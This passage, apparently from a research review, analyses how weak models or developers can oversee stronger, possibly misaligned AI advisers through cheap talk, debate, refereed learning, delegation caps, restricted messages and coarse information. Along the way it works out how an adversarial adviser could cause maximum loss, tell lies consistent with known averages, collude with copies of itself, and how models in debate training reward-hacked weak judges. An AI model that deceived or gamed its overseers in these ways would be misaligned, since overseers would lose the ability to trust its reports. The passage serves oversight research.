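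An adviser that lies about its digit moves the grant by at least 0.09. If it wants only 0.04 more than the job needs, lying overshoots the grant it wants by at least as much as telling the truth falls short of it. Both advisers therefore report honestly, and the receiver's loss is about 0.000008. The loss is 0.0132 with one adviser and 0.0016 when the receiver lets an adviser make the decision.

Every pair of digits also corresponds to a real cell, so mistakes never produce an impossible combination. If each adviser completely misread the state 1 percent of the time and both followed the code, the loss would be about 0.003. Ambrus and Lu prove that when such mistakes are rare enough and the range is large compared with the biases, the receiver can get arbitrarily close to knowing the state.

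Small errors around the true value are harder to handle. An adviser that sees a value near the edge of a cell cannot tell which digit the other will report, so the code fails. Ambrus and Lu avoid this problem with a neutral mediator or a second round of messages, but they do not know in general how much a single round can reveal.

### How people play these games

Lai and colleagues tested Battaglini's idea with 492 participants in Taiwan. The state had two parts, left or right and up or down, and the receiver chose one of four matching actions. Overall, each adviser preferred a different action than the receiver did, but agreed with the receiver on one part. Receivers identified the state 39 percent of the time with one adviser and 48 percent with two, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing.

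Adding a second adviser helped more when each adviser agreed with the receiver on its own part, whatever the other adviser did. Receivers were then right 45 percent of the time with one adviser and 73 percent with two. In the original game, limiting each adviser to its own part raised accuracy from 48 to 84 percent. But when the researchers removed one of the four states, so that a lie could produce an impossible combination, the share of rounds with honest and successful communication fell from 84 to 50 percent.

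Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, ran a similar experiment with many more possible states. Full revelation occurred only in particular settings, and advisers tended to exaggerate. The effect of limiting messages is probably the most useful finding for a developer, and the limit is easy to copy. The receiver can accept only the strong model's answer to the assigned question and discard the rest.

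### Competition among misaligned models

Battaglini's receiver has to work out which question to ask which adviser. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* when competition alone can make several misaligned models as useful as one aligned model. They require that some weighted average of the models' payoffs, plus a constant, match the user's payoff to within an error ε. No single model's payoff has to be close to the user's, and the user does not have to know the weights.

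In their leading example, a doctor asks several AI models which drug to prescribe. Each model's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus k if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. If there are two drugs, each with its own model, exactly one model gets k whichever drug the doctor chooses, so the average payoff is the patient's benefit plus k/2. Since k/2 is a constant, the condition holds exactly. If there is also a third drug whose maker has no model, the average includes the extra k/2 only when the doctor chooses one of the first two drugs. The best constant is then k/4, which leaves an error of k/4.

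Collina and colleagues prove three main results:

- **Consulting every model.** Each provider commits to a rule for how its model talks, and the user sees these rules. If an aligned model could tell the user the best action, then in every equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than with that model.
- **A less strategic user.** The user honestly reports their current estimates and usually, but not always, picks the action that looks best. If the user's information and the models' information overlap in a suitable way, the user still does nearly as well as with all the information.
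- **Choosing one model.** The user tests all the models and then deals only with the best one. The loss is again at most 2ε, with no assumption about how the information overlaps.

The first proof uses the fact that, in equilibrium, no provider can gain by making its model fully honest. Each provider therefore gets at least as much as it would if the user knew the best action, and the same is true of the weighted average of their payoffs. That average is within ε of the user's payoff in both cases, so the user gets at most 2ε less than they would if they knew the best action.

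The second result is hard to apply because its error bound shrinks very slowly as the conversation gets longer. With two actions and a 5 percent chance of failure, reducing just one of the error terms to 0.1 takes more than 10¹⁴ rounds. Real conversations may settle much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The third result requires the user to measure which model serves them best, which a weak receiver often cannot do.

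All three results also rely on commitment. Suppose that in the accept-or-reject example, one strong model's payoff is the weak model's plus 20 for every item accepted, and another's is the weak model's minus 20 for every item accepted. Their average is the weak model's payoff. If both strong models commit to rules that the weak model can see, it earns 0.95 in every equilibrium. With cheap talk it earns at most 0.45, because one adviser always wants acceptance and the other always wants rejection. Visible rules let the weak model identify which adviser has stopped being honest and listen to the other, which fixed weights alone do not.

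The experiments mainly test whether the weighted-average condition is realistic. Collina and colleagues used 100 variations of a prompt to imitate imperfectly aligned models. The best weighted average had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single model on moral judgments, and about 71 percent less on film ratings. A simple average did worse than the best single model on film ratings. In survey data, mixtures of language models' answers matched people's opinions better than any one model did. In simulations of the game in which the user picks one model, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicted.

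These results are encouraging when models err in different directions. But if every model gains something when the receiver accepts its work, every weighted average contains that bias. Collina and colleagues suggest that if training is meant to match the user's goal but often fails, the errors may roughly cancel across many models. However, errors caused by a flaw common to all the training methods would not cancel.

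### What one honest adviser among two is worth

A weak model that can check a single claim can learn much more from two advisers who disagree than from one. A single untrusted adviser could not help it confirm that a log of a million entries was clean. Now suppose two advisers have read the log and at least one of them is honest, though the weak model does not know which. If the log contains a bad entry, the honest adviser will name it, and the weak model can check that entry. If neither adviser names an entry that turns out to be bad, the log is clean.

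The same approach works for a long calculation. Suppose two advisers disagree about the result of a million steps. The receiver asks both for the intermediate result at the halfway point. If those results differ, the disagreement began in the first half. Otherwise, it began in the second. About twenty questions like this narrow the disagreement to a single step, which the receiver can compute itself.

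*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) applies this idea to choosing the more accurate of two models. In one example, the models predict how proteins interact, and finding the true answer requires an expensive experiment. Two advisers report the models' predictions and the true answers for a sample of proteins. If the advisers disagree about any value, the learner checks one disputed value and from then on believes whichever adviser got it right.

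If the two models rarely disagree, an ordinary sample may contain no case that separates them. Canetti and colleagues therefore designed a way for the advisers to supply random cases on which the models differ, without letting a dishonest adviser choose them. When predictions are either right or wrong and all inputs count equally, the learner looks up the truth only once and very probably picks a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one. To be as precise with a single adviser, it would have to look up the truth for almost every possible input. The honest adviser does more of the work instead, and may need an exponential number of queries if it knows nothing about the models in advance.

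The guarantee assumes one adviser is honest. If both report the same false value, the learner sees no dispute and never checks. Canetti and colleagues note that such protocols often seem to work with two strategic advisers too, as long as their goals are opposed.

Debate applies the same idea to arguments in ordinary language. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two strong models argue for opposite answers while a weaker judge picks the winner. They proved that, with perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE (summarized in *The Oversight Game*, 2025). A single prover is also enough, but only if the judge can turn the claim into exact mathematics and ask random questions about it.

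*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model writes a large software change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value. The writer traces through the function, and the reviewer disputes what a library call does, until they disagree only about which version of the library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

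### Arguments too tangled to refute

A reviewer can do this only if it can find the flaw. A dishonest debater may break an easy question into parts so difficult that its opponent can't tell which one is false, even though both know that one must be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and note that it arose naturally in earlier experiments. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a critic that has to guess the false step will be right 0.1 percent of the time.

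Their solution is prover-estimator debate, in which the critic does not have to find the flaw. The prover breaks its claim into parts, and the critic, now called the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins.

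In the example with 1,000 steps, the estimator can give each step a 99.9 percent probability of being correct and still give the whole argument a probability near zero. These estimates are consistent because a 0.1 percent chance of error in each step can add up to near certainty that one step is false. A dishonest prover that cannot identify the false step has no way to show that any particular estimate is wrong.

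An honest prover can lose in the same way. If an argument needs all 1,000 of its steps, tiny doubts about each are enough to defeat it, even if every step is true. The protocol therefore accepts only "stable" arguments, whose conclusions hold despite small changes in the probabilities of their parts. Code with many overlapping tests might qualify, because the argument that it is correct still holds if any one test is slightly doubtful.

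Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it has a stable argument made of parts it can solve. Even when the argument is unstable, an honest estimator with about as much computation as the dishonest prover can win on average. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability incorrectly. The protocol protects the judge from false arguments by rejecting some true ones, so it is best suited to decisions where wrongly accepting a claim is much worse than wrongly rejecting one.

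### Weak models as judges of debates

Short debates in 2022 did not make judges more accurate on a reading test. By 2024, researchers had found that debate helped judges that could not see a text the debaters had read, but it helped less reliably when judges and debaters had the same information.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested current models on programming and logic problems, where the judge could see the problem and the proposed answer. In three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over hearing only from the model that proposed the answer. The score gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers, which judges accepted less often by 7 to 10 percentage points. A single critique did about as well as a longer exchange.

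In the other two pairings, debate made no measurable difference. The critics were about as good as the judges at spotting wrong answers, and the judges checked much less of the work themselves once a critic had spoken. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* concludes that, for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge must treat what the critic says as a claim to check. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test whether both conditions hold before relying on debate.

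*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that are harder for a judge to check. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. Judges answered before and after reading the debate.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant |
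|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | no |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | no |

The researchers chose the human judges so that about half began with a mistaken view of the topic, which is partly why their starting scores were so low. Among the small open models, Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, about what guessing would score. People did not improve after talking to a single model that argued for one answer.

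The two sets of experiments differ in many ways, but theory would predict the contrast. A critic can point a judge to a line of code or a test case that the judge can check. The judge can check little when given two confident accounts of an obscure event, and may switch to a wrong answer when it would have answered correctly on its own.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a strong model on mathematics problems. Without a critic, the model learned to produce wrong solutions that a weaker judge accepted. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent, then declined while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and held up for many more training steps. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between that figure and the peak without a critic.

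The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. Two opposed advisers are therefore not enough by themselves, because both will look for weaknesses in the judge as well as in each other's arguments.

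### Collusion and shared mistakes

Most of these methods assume that the advisers act separately. The proofs by Collina and colleagues, for example, cover only what one provider could gain by changing its model while the others stay the same. Advisers that coordinate can often gain more.

Suppose adviser 1 wants 0.2 more time, adviser 2 wants 0.2 more memory, and the receiver asks adviser 1 about memory and adviser 2 about time. If both are honest, each adviser loses 0.04 and the receiver loses nothing. If both overstate by 0.1, each adviser loses 0.02, and so does the receiver. Overstating raises an adviser's own loss by 0.01, so each would prefer that only the other did it. Two unrelated models that meet once might be unable to enforce such a deal. Copies of the same model might manage it without communicating, if each expects the other to reason as it does.

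Copies also protect much less against dishonesty than independent advisers do. Suppose each of two advisers is 90 percent likely to be honest. If their honesty is independent, the chance that at least one is honest is 99 percent. If they are copies with the same hidden goal, that chance is only 90 percent, and refereed learning fails in the other 10 percent of cases.

Honest advisers can also make the same mistakes. Suppose 5 percent of the work is faulty, and each adviser approves 90 percent of good work and 20 percent of faulty work. About 1.2 percent of the work that one adviser approves will be faulty. If a second adviser with independent errors also approves the work, the faulty share falls to about 0.26 percent, but if the second adviser makes exactly the same errors, the share stays at 1.2 percent.

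There is strong evidence that language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, as were models from the same developer or with the same architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable.

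Using models from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged other models' answers, judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between ordinary language models and models built for making decisions. A developer should therefore measure how often two advisers make the same mistakes on questions with known answers, and not assume they are independent because different companies made them.

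Some variety still seems worthwhile. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied model judges from 58 to 64 percent, while panels made up of copies of one model got slightly worse. In three-judge panels of copies, judges in the minority often gave in to the majority, and they did so more often when they had been right (26 percent) than when they had been wrong (18 percent). Forcing such panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. With human judges, combining separate votes worked best. Advisers should probably also answer before they see one another's answers.

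A receiver can use disagreement among advisers to decide which answers to check, but a mistake that all the advisers share produces no disagreement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested a method that looks for contradictions among models' answers and found that it misses shared errors that are consistent with one another. The receiver therefore also has to check some of the answers on which all the advisers agree. If 1 percent of those answers are wrong, it needs about 300 random checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error.

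## Should the receiver limit what the adviser sees, says or decides?

Adding advisers does not protect against a goal or a mistake they all share. A developer can also restrict a single adviser by fixing the actions it may choose from, the messages it may send or the data it may use.

### Letting the adviser decide, up to a cap

In the computing-budget example, the strong model is biased toward granting b more than a job needs. When b is small, the receiver loses less by letting the strong model choose the grant than by hearing its advice and then choosing. The receiver can do even better with delegation, which means fixing a set of permitted actions, letting the adviser pick one, and carrying out that choice.

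Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, trace the problem to Holmström, who proved in 1977 that the best set of actions to permit is an interval when the state is uniformly distributed, losses are squared and the bias is constant. In 1991, Melumad and Shibano let the bias vary with the state and found that an interval remains best unless the bias is very sensitive to the state, in which case the receiver should permit only two actions. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show more generally that an interval is best when the two parties' preferences are close enough.

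If the adviser would always grant b more than a job needs, the receiver should cap its grants. A cap c limits the grant on every job that needs more than c − b, and those jobs need (c − b + 1)/2 on average. The best cap for the receiver equals that average, so c = 1 − b. With b = 0.12, the strong model may grant up to 0.88. It grants 0.12 more than needed on jobs that need less than 0.76, and 0.88 on all the others.

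On the first 1 − 2b of the range, the receiver loses b². On the rest, the grant goes from b too large to b too small, which adds 2b³/3. The total loss is

b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² − (4/3)b³.

At b = 0.12 this loss is about 0.012, roughly a third of the 0.035 that the receiver loses when the two only talk. The cap falls as the bias grows, and at b = 1/2 only one useful action is left. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) prove in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that no other rule does better in this game, even one with lotteries. The receiver could hold average grants below what the adviser wants by making larger grants riskier, but the risk would lower its payoff by more than the smaller grants would raise it.

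Even without a cap, delegation beats talk here as long as talk conveys any information. With N intervals, the loss from talk is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, which is greater than the loss from delegation, b², whenever N is at least 2. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) finds the same pattern in a broader setting when the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the receiver's uncertainty.

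The receiver gains only if it does not reconsider the adviser's choice. Suppose the strong model picks 0.62 and the weak model, knowing that b = 0.12, infers that the job needs 0.50 and grants that instead. A strong model that expects this correction will ask for more, so it will exaggerate and the weak model will discount again. A developer should therefore have a program carry out any permitted choice without asking the weak model. Dessein finds that even keeping a veto usually makes the receiver worse off unless the conflict is extreme. That result is about a biased adviser, though, and I would still keep a veto for choices that fail an independent check.

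Freedom to choose can also give an adviser a reason to find out the facts. In Ball and Gao's model, the adviser must make an effort to learn the state. If its bias is small, the best set of allowed actions has a cap and excludes actions close to the one the adviser would choose if it had learned nothing. In the budget example, a strong model that had not examined a job would grant 0.62, so the receiver might forbid grants close to 0.62. A strong model that skipped the work would have to settle for a grant it likes less.

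### What an adviser with other aims could do with the same freedom

The cap of 0.88 is right only for a bias of 0.12. If the true bias is above about 0.36, the receiver does worse with the cap than it would by ignoring the adviser and always granting 0.5. At a true bias of 0.5, it loses 0.137 with the cap, compared with 0.083 if it ignores the adviser.

An enemy would do far more damage. It would grant 0.88 to the jobs that need little and nothing to the jobs that need a lot, for an average loss of 0.50. The receiver can reduce this loss by also setting a floor of 0.12, which doesn't affect the expected adviser because it never grants less than that. With the floor, the enemy can still cause a loss of 0.42, five times the loss from ignoring it. The receiver could ignore the enemy if it were only taking advice, but not once it has bound itself to accept the adviser's choice. Narrowing the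 permitted range toward the middle limits the damage in the same way as clipping extreme reports.

Delegation has no advantage in the accept-or-reject example, because letting the adviser choose between two actions is the same as doing what it says.

The receiver may also not know how often each level of need occurs. If it knows the adviser's bias b, the cap of 1 − b still protects it, because the grant never misses the need by more than b. In *Prior-Free Delegation*, McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026) look for the rule with the best guarantee against every possible distribution of need. For an adviser that wants too much, the rule has up to three parts. It grants low requests in full, answers higher ones with a different lottery for each request, and treats all the highest requests alike.

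McGovern and colleagues also consider several decisions at once. If the receiver knows nothing about how the states are distributed or related, and preferences meet certain symmetry conditions, it should delegate each decision separately. They contrast this with a 2014 paper by Frankel, in which the receiver knows the distribution but is unsure what the adviser wants. In that case, the rules with the best guarantee link decisions through rankings, budgets or quotas, so a quota is a sensible precaution when the adviser's motives are in doubt.

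### Adding noise to the messages

An unreliable channel can sometimes help when the receiver cannot commit to accepting the adviser's choice. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives an example with b = 0.1. Over a perfect channel, the adviser can credibly say only whether the need is above or below 0.3, and the receiver loses 0.0308.

Now suppose the channel loses one message in 126 at random. The adviser sends nothing if the job needs less than 0.04, one message if it needs between 0.04 and 0.32, and a different message if it needs more. A receiver that gets no message can't tell whether the job is tiny or the message was lost, so it grants 0.10 instead of 0.02. When the job needs nothing, the adviser's preferred grant is 0.10, so it no longer has a reason to exaggerate. The channel can now support three intervals instead of two, and the loss falls to 0.0300.

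Blume and colleagues credit the idea to Myerson, who in 1991 described a game in which two players could communicate if they used a carrier pigeon that arrived only half the time, but not if they used a reliable messenger.

A trusted mediator between the two parties could add the noise deliberately. Goltsman and colleagues prove that, for any bias b up to 1/2, no mediator can bring the receiver's loss below b(1 − b)/3. The right amount of noise achieves this minimum, as in the example above. A mediator that only forwards or withholds information doesn't help, because the adviser could have withheld it itself. Two rounds of conversation do as well as the best mediator when b is at most 1/8, but nothing works when b is above 1/2.

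The improvement is usually small. At b = 0.12, the best mediator reduces the loss from talk by about 0.1 percent, while capped delegation reduces it by two-thirds. Noise helps more when b is between 1/4 and 1/2, where ordinary talk conveys nothing, but setting the right level requires knowing b. Noise doesn't protect against an enemy, and a developer would rarely have good reason to use it.

### Short messages and a list of approved responses

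A k-bit message can select among at most 2ᵏ responses. If the developer has listed and approved every response in advance, the adviser can do no more harm than the worst of them would do in the worst state.

Suppose the receiver divides the range of possible needs into 2ᵏ equal parts and grants the midpoint of whichever part the adviser names. An honest, unbiased adviser then leaves a loss of 1/(12 × 4ᵏ), because each extra bit halves the width of the parts. An enemy names the part whose midpoint is farthest from the truth.

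| Message length | Possible grants | Loss with an honest adviser | Loss with an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 1 bit | 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.021 | 0.271 |
| 2 bits | 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 or 0.875 | 0.005 | 0.411 |
| 3 bits | eight values from 0.0625 to 0.9375 | 0.001 | 0.493 |
| No limit | anything from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.583 |

The first bit brings most of the benefit. With these grants, the first bit is worth having if the adviser is more than 75 percent likely to be honest, the second only above 90 percent, and the third only above about 95 percent.

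The table shows that an enemy can use a single bit to give 0.75 to a job that needs nothing, so a short message is not safe by itself. The protection comes from someone approving the list, and a short message helps by keeping the list small enough to approve. If an error above 0.6 would be unacceptable, every grant on the list has to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and then a longer message can't cause a larger error. In the accept-or-reject example, no list that includes "accept" can rule out the loss of 10 from a faulty item. The developer also has to consider responses together, because twenty small code changes that each look harmless may be dangerous in combination, and a thousand one-bit answers can select any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences.

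A fixed list is a form of delegation, so it can also restrain a biased adviser. With b = 0.12 and the four grants in the table, the adviser picks the grant closest to its preference and the receiver loses 0.016, less than half of what it loses from talk.

Free text does not meet the condition. A reply of 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries up to about 1,560 bits. That allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies, too many to list or to test on the weak model. The weak model might treat a sentence in the reply as an instruction, or accept a false argument. If it keeps the text in its working memory, the text may also affect later, unrelated decisions.

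A character limit does little about this, because even a short sentence can take far more forms than anyone could test. The developer can instead have an ordinary program read the reply, accept only a number from the approved list and discard everything else. The developer can also let the weak model read the full text but restrict what it can do afterward. If its only possible outputs are four approved grants, the adviser can cause at most the losses in the two-bit row, however persuasive its text is. This works only if the weak model carries nothing over from one decision to the next.

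Short answers leave no room for evidence, so a receiver that sees only "option 3" can't check the reasoning behind it. Long messages are much less of a problem when a fixed proof checker reads them, because no text can make a sound checker accept a false claim.

### Giving the adviser coarser information

A biased adviser gains nothing by lying when the possible states are far enough apart, and a developer can create that condition by giving the adviser coarser information. Suppose the strong model learns only which quarter of the range a job's need falls in. With a bias of b = 0.12, it reports the quarter truthfully, and the receiver grants the midpoint of that quarter, with a loss of only 0.0052.

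The method works for any number of equal ranges up to 1/(2b). The receiver's loss in the budget example depends on the method as follows:

| Bias b | Talk | Talk through the best mediator | Adviser decides, up to 1 − b | Talk, with coarser information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0128 | 0.0015 | 0.0006 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0352 | 0.0121 | 0.0052 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0293 | 0.0208 |
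| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0540 | 0.0833 |

Ivanov (2010), in *Informational control and organizational design*, shows that limiting an expert's precision can make communication better than delegation, reversing Dessein's result. The method also has the advantage that the receiver doesn't have to commit to anything. At b = 0.30 it fails, because even two equal ranges are too close together to keep the adviser honest.

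Its main weakness is that the developer must control what the strong model knows. That may be possible for a missing fact, such as a measurement that the developer can round before passing it on. It is much harder when the developer wants the strong model for its calculations, since a model that can calculate an answer can usually do so precisely.

### A lie that fits everything the receiver knows

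An adviser can also mislead the receiver about what a piece of data means. In the September 2025 version of their paper, Fudenberg and Liang give an example in which a risky treatment works for 40 percent of patients. As before, a treatment earns 1 if it works and loses 1 if it fails, so without further information the designer should treat nobody and earn 0.

The designer now picks an attribute that 40 percent of patients have and asks an AI how that attribute relates to the need for treatment. In the best case, the patients with the attribute are exactly the ones who need treatment, and the AI reports this. The designer treats them and earns 0.4.

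In the worst case, the attribute is just as informative, but the AI reports that none of the patients who have it need treatment and that two-thirds of the others do. Two-thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so the report matches the known average and the designer can't detect the lie. The designer then treats the 60 percent who lack the attribute, none of whom need treatment, and loses 0.6.

The AI has less room to lie when the attribute is rarer. If just under 20 percent of patients have it, the AI can no longer get the others treated. It would have to claim that at least half of those others need treatment, which would be more than 40 percent of all patients. At most, it can get the small group treated by mistake.

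| Attribute the AI may use | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One that just under 20 percent have | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| One that 40 percent have | 0.4 | −0.6 |

These three options are the corners of the frontier between the best and worst cases. Moving from no attribute to the rare one adds as much to the best case as it takes from the worst. Moving from the rare one to the common one adds 0.2 to the best case but takes 0.4 from the worst. A designer who weighs the two cases by α, the probability that the AI is honest, should give the AI no attribute if α is below 1/2, the rare one if α is between 1/2 and 2/3, and the common one if α is above 2/3.

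When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the tradeoff is one for one throughout, and the designer can set the size of the group by how much harm is tolerable. If 30 percent need treatment and the designer will accept mistreating at most 10 percent, the attributes should single out no more than 10 percent of patients in total, whether in one group or several.

In the accept-or-reject example, large groups can be worse in both cases. Suppose an attribute marks 5 percent of the items, the same share as are faulty. The known fault rate then limits a lie just as a quota on flags does, and the receiver earns 0.95 at best and 0.40 at worst. The adviser can't get the other 95 percent rejected, because at least one in eleven of them would have to be faulty and at most one in nineteen can be.

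Now suppose the attribute splits the items in half. An honest adviser can at best say that all the faults are in one half. Rejecting that half also throws out a lot of good work, so the receiver earns only 0.50. An enemy can claim that the faults are in the wrong half. If the claim were true, 10 percent of that half would be faulty, which is just enough for the receiver to reject it. The receiver would then end up with −0.05.

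The designer can limit lies further if it knows something about how informative an attribute could be. Fudenberg and Liang find that when at most a third of patients need treatment, a moderately cautious designer should choose attributes that can prove that a patient needs treatment but can never rule it out. Suppose 30 percent need treatment and α is 1/2, at which an AI with unrestricted attributes has an average payoff of zero. The best attribute identifies about 16 percent of patients as needing treatment and leaves every group with at least a 16 percent rate of need. The payoff is then about 0.16 in the best case and −0.11 in the worst. The loss is smaller than the gain because even the wrong group contains some patients who benefit. With limits of this kind, an AI can be useful with α as low as 0.29, but the designer has to be sure that the limits hold.

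Fudenberg and Liang assume that even the misaligned AI knows exactly how every attribute relates to the need for treatment, so their limits, unlike coarser information, don't depend on keeping the AI ignorant. They depend on the designer applying a rule that uses only the chosen attributes, and knowing the overall rate of need and how common each attribute is. If the AI could instead name individual patients to treat, it could use anything it knew about them, and choosing a rare attribute would no longer limit the harm.

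## Do language models advise and listen as the theory assumes?

Most of the results so far assume an adviser that picks its messages to suit its own payoff, and a receiver that knows how to interpret them. In experiments, language models in both roles often behave differently. In the main test of models as advisers, the models revealed far more than theory predicts. As receivers, some models give up correct answers when they get bad advice.

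### Advisers that state the truth plus their bias

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same game as the computing-budget example. Each model reads the state t, the bias b and the payoff rules, and sends one message. The study used five biases, several prompt versions and 200 values of t for each combination, with 39,569 calls in total.

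They scored how much the messages revealed about t. A score of 1 means that a message reveals which twentieth of the range t lies in, and 0 means that it reveals nothing. The averages below leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4 percent of its answers.

| Bias b | Information in the most informative equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
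| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The messages became less informative as the bias grew, as theory predicts, but with any bias they still carried 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the best equilibrium allows. The models typically reported t + b, the action they were supposed to want, rather than a vague interval. With no bias they reported t exactly, and at b = 0.01, 99.5 percent of reports were within 0.002 of t + b. Telling the models to maximize their payoff, or that honesty was important, barely changed how much they revealed.

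Another version of the prompt stated how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. The four models that reason before answering then often stated a correct interval. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent. At b = 0.04, GPT-5.5 put two of its boundaries at 0.1803 and 0.5118, almost exactly the 0.18 and 0.51 in the worked example. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 succeeded less often, and the four models without reasoning almost never did.

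A model that states a correct interval may not have worked it out, because the formula is well known and probably appears in training data. As a check, Hasani Balyani and colleagues also gave the models an impossibly high count of intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the count and stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of its messages. GPT-5.5 mostly followed the impossible count and sent labels such as "Interval 9."

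### A misreading that hid the result

The researchers' first analysis missed much of this. Their program took the first number in each message and used it to estimate t. That worked when the models sent plain numbers, but the hint about intervals changed the format. The program read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, then treated both as points on the same scale. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 had stated the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80 percent of its messages, but the program reported only two intervals. Because of a separate mistake in the formula for counting intervals, the program could never find more than two.

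Hasani Balyani and colleagues corrected both errors and added a simpler check that looks for a correct interval in the text of each message, without estimating anything. They also tried a decoder that used only a neural network's numerical summary of each message. This decoder could not recover the values of numbers written as text, so it made almost complete disclosure look like babbling.

A weak model could make the same kind of mistake by concluding that an adviser's messages are worthless when it has only misread their format. Requiring answers in a fixed format would help, and so would checking the decoding rule on cases where the adviser has no reason to mislead.

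### Why this openness is no guarantee

Revealing everything was also the best choice for the adviser in this test. The "receiver" was a statistical procedure fitted to the model's own messages and the true values of t. If a model always adds 0.04, the procedure learns to subtract 0.04 and recovers t. The adviser then loses b², or 0.0016. If the adviser used the four equilibrium intervals instead, it would lose 0.0148, about nine times as much. Telling the models the number of intervals raised their own losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't show what these models would do if vagueness lowered their losses.

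A report of t + b is also what a self-interested adviser would send to a receiver that believes every report. The receiver in the test could undo the exaggeration because it had been fitted to examples with known answers. A weak model may have few such examples, and it won't learn the strong model's bias from the prompt. If the strong model can recognize the examples, it can report accurately on those and exaggerate elsewhere.

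None of the advisers in the test was adversarial, and each had only one number to report. The results are good evidence that current models don't automatically hide information when a prompt gives them a small conflict of interest. They provide little evidence about a model that acquired a different goal in training.

### How people play the same game

People also reveal more than theory predicts. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) reports an experiment in which the state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and the receiver chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The sender wanted the receiver to choose a number 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4 higher than the state. Senders revealed less as this gap grew, but still more than the best equilibrium allows. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Blume, Lai and Lim for the same two patterns.

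When the difference was 4, the only equilibrium was babbling, so a message of "5" should have carried no information about the state. But when senders said "5," the state was 1 about 44 percent of the time and averaged 3.25. A receiver that knew how senders actually behaved would have chosen 3 and earned about 80 points on average, compared with about 70 for one that chose 5, either because it believed the message or because it ignored it.

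Cai and Wang explain the results by sorting participants into types. Some senders always tell the truth, and some receivers always believe them. They call a slightly more strategic sender a "liar" because it states the action it wants the receiver to take. A receiver that expects this subtracts the bias from the message. Each further type responds to the one before. Most of the language models behaved like the "liar," and the fitted receiver behaved like the type that subtracts the bias.

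This kind of openness may not last. Cai and Wang saw no clear learning over 31 rounds, but in a two-sender experiment, Minozzi and Woon (2016, *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*) found that senders exaggerated more over time and communication broke down.

### Advisers that learn from reward

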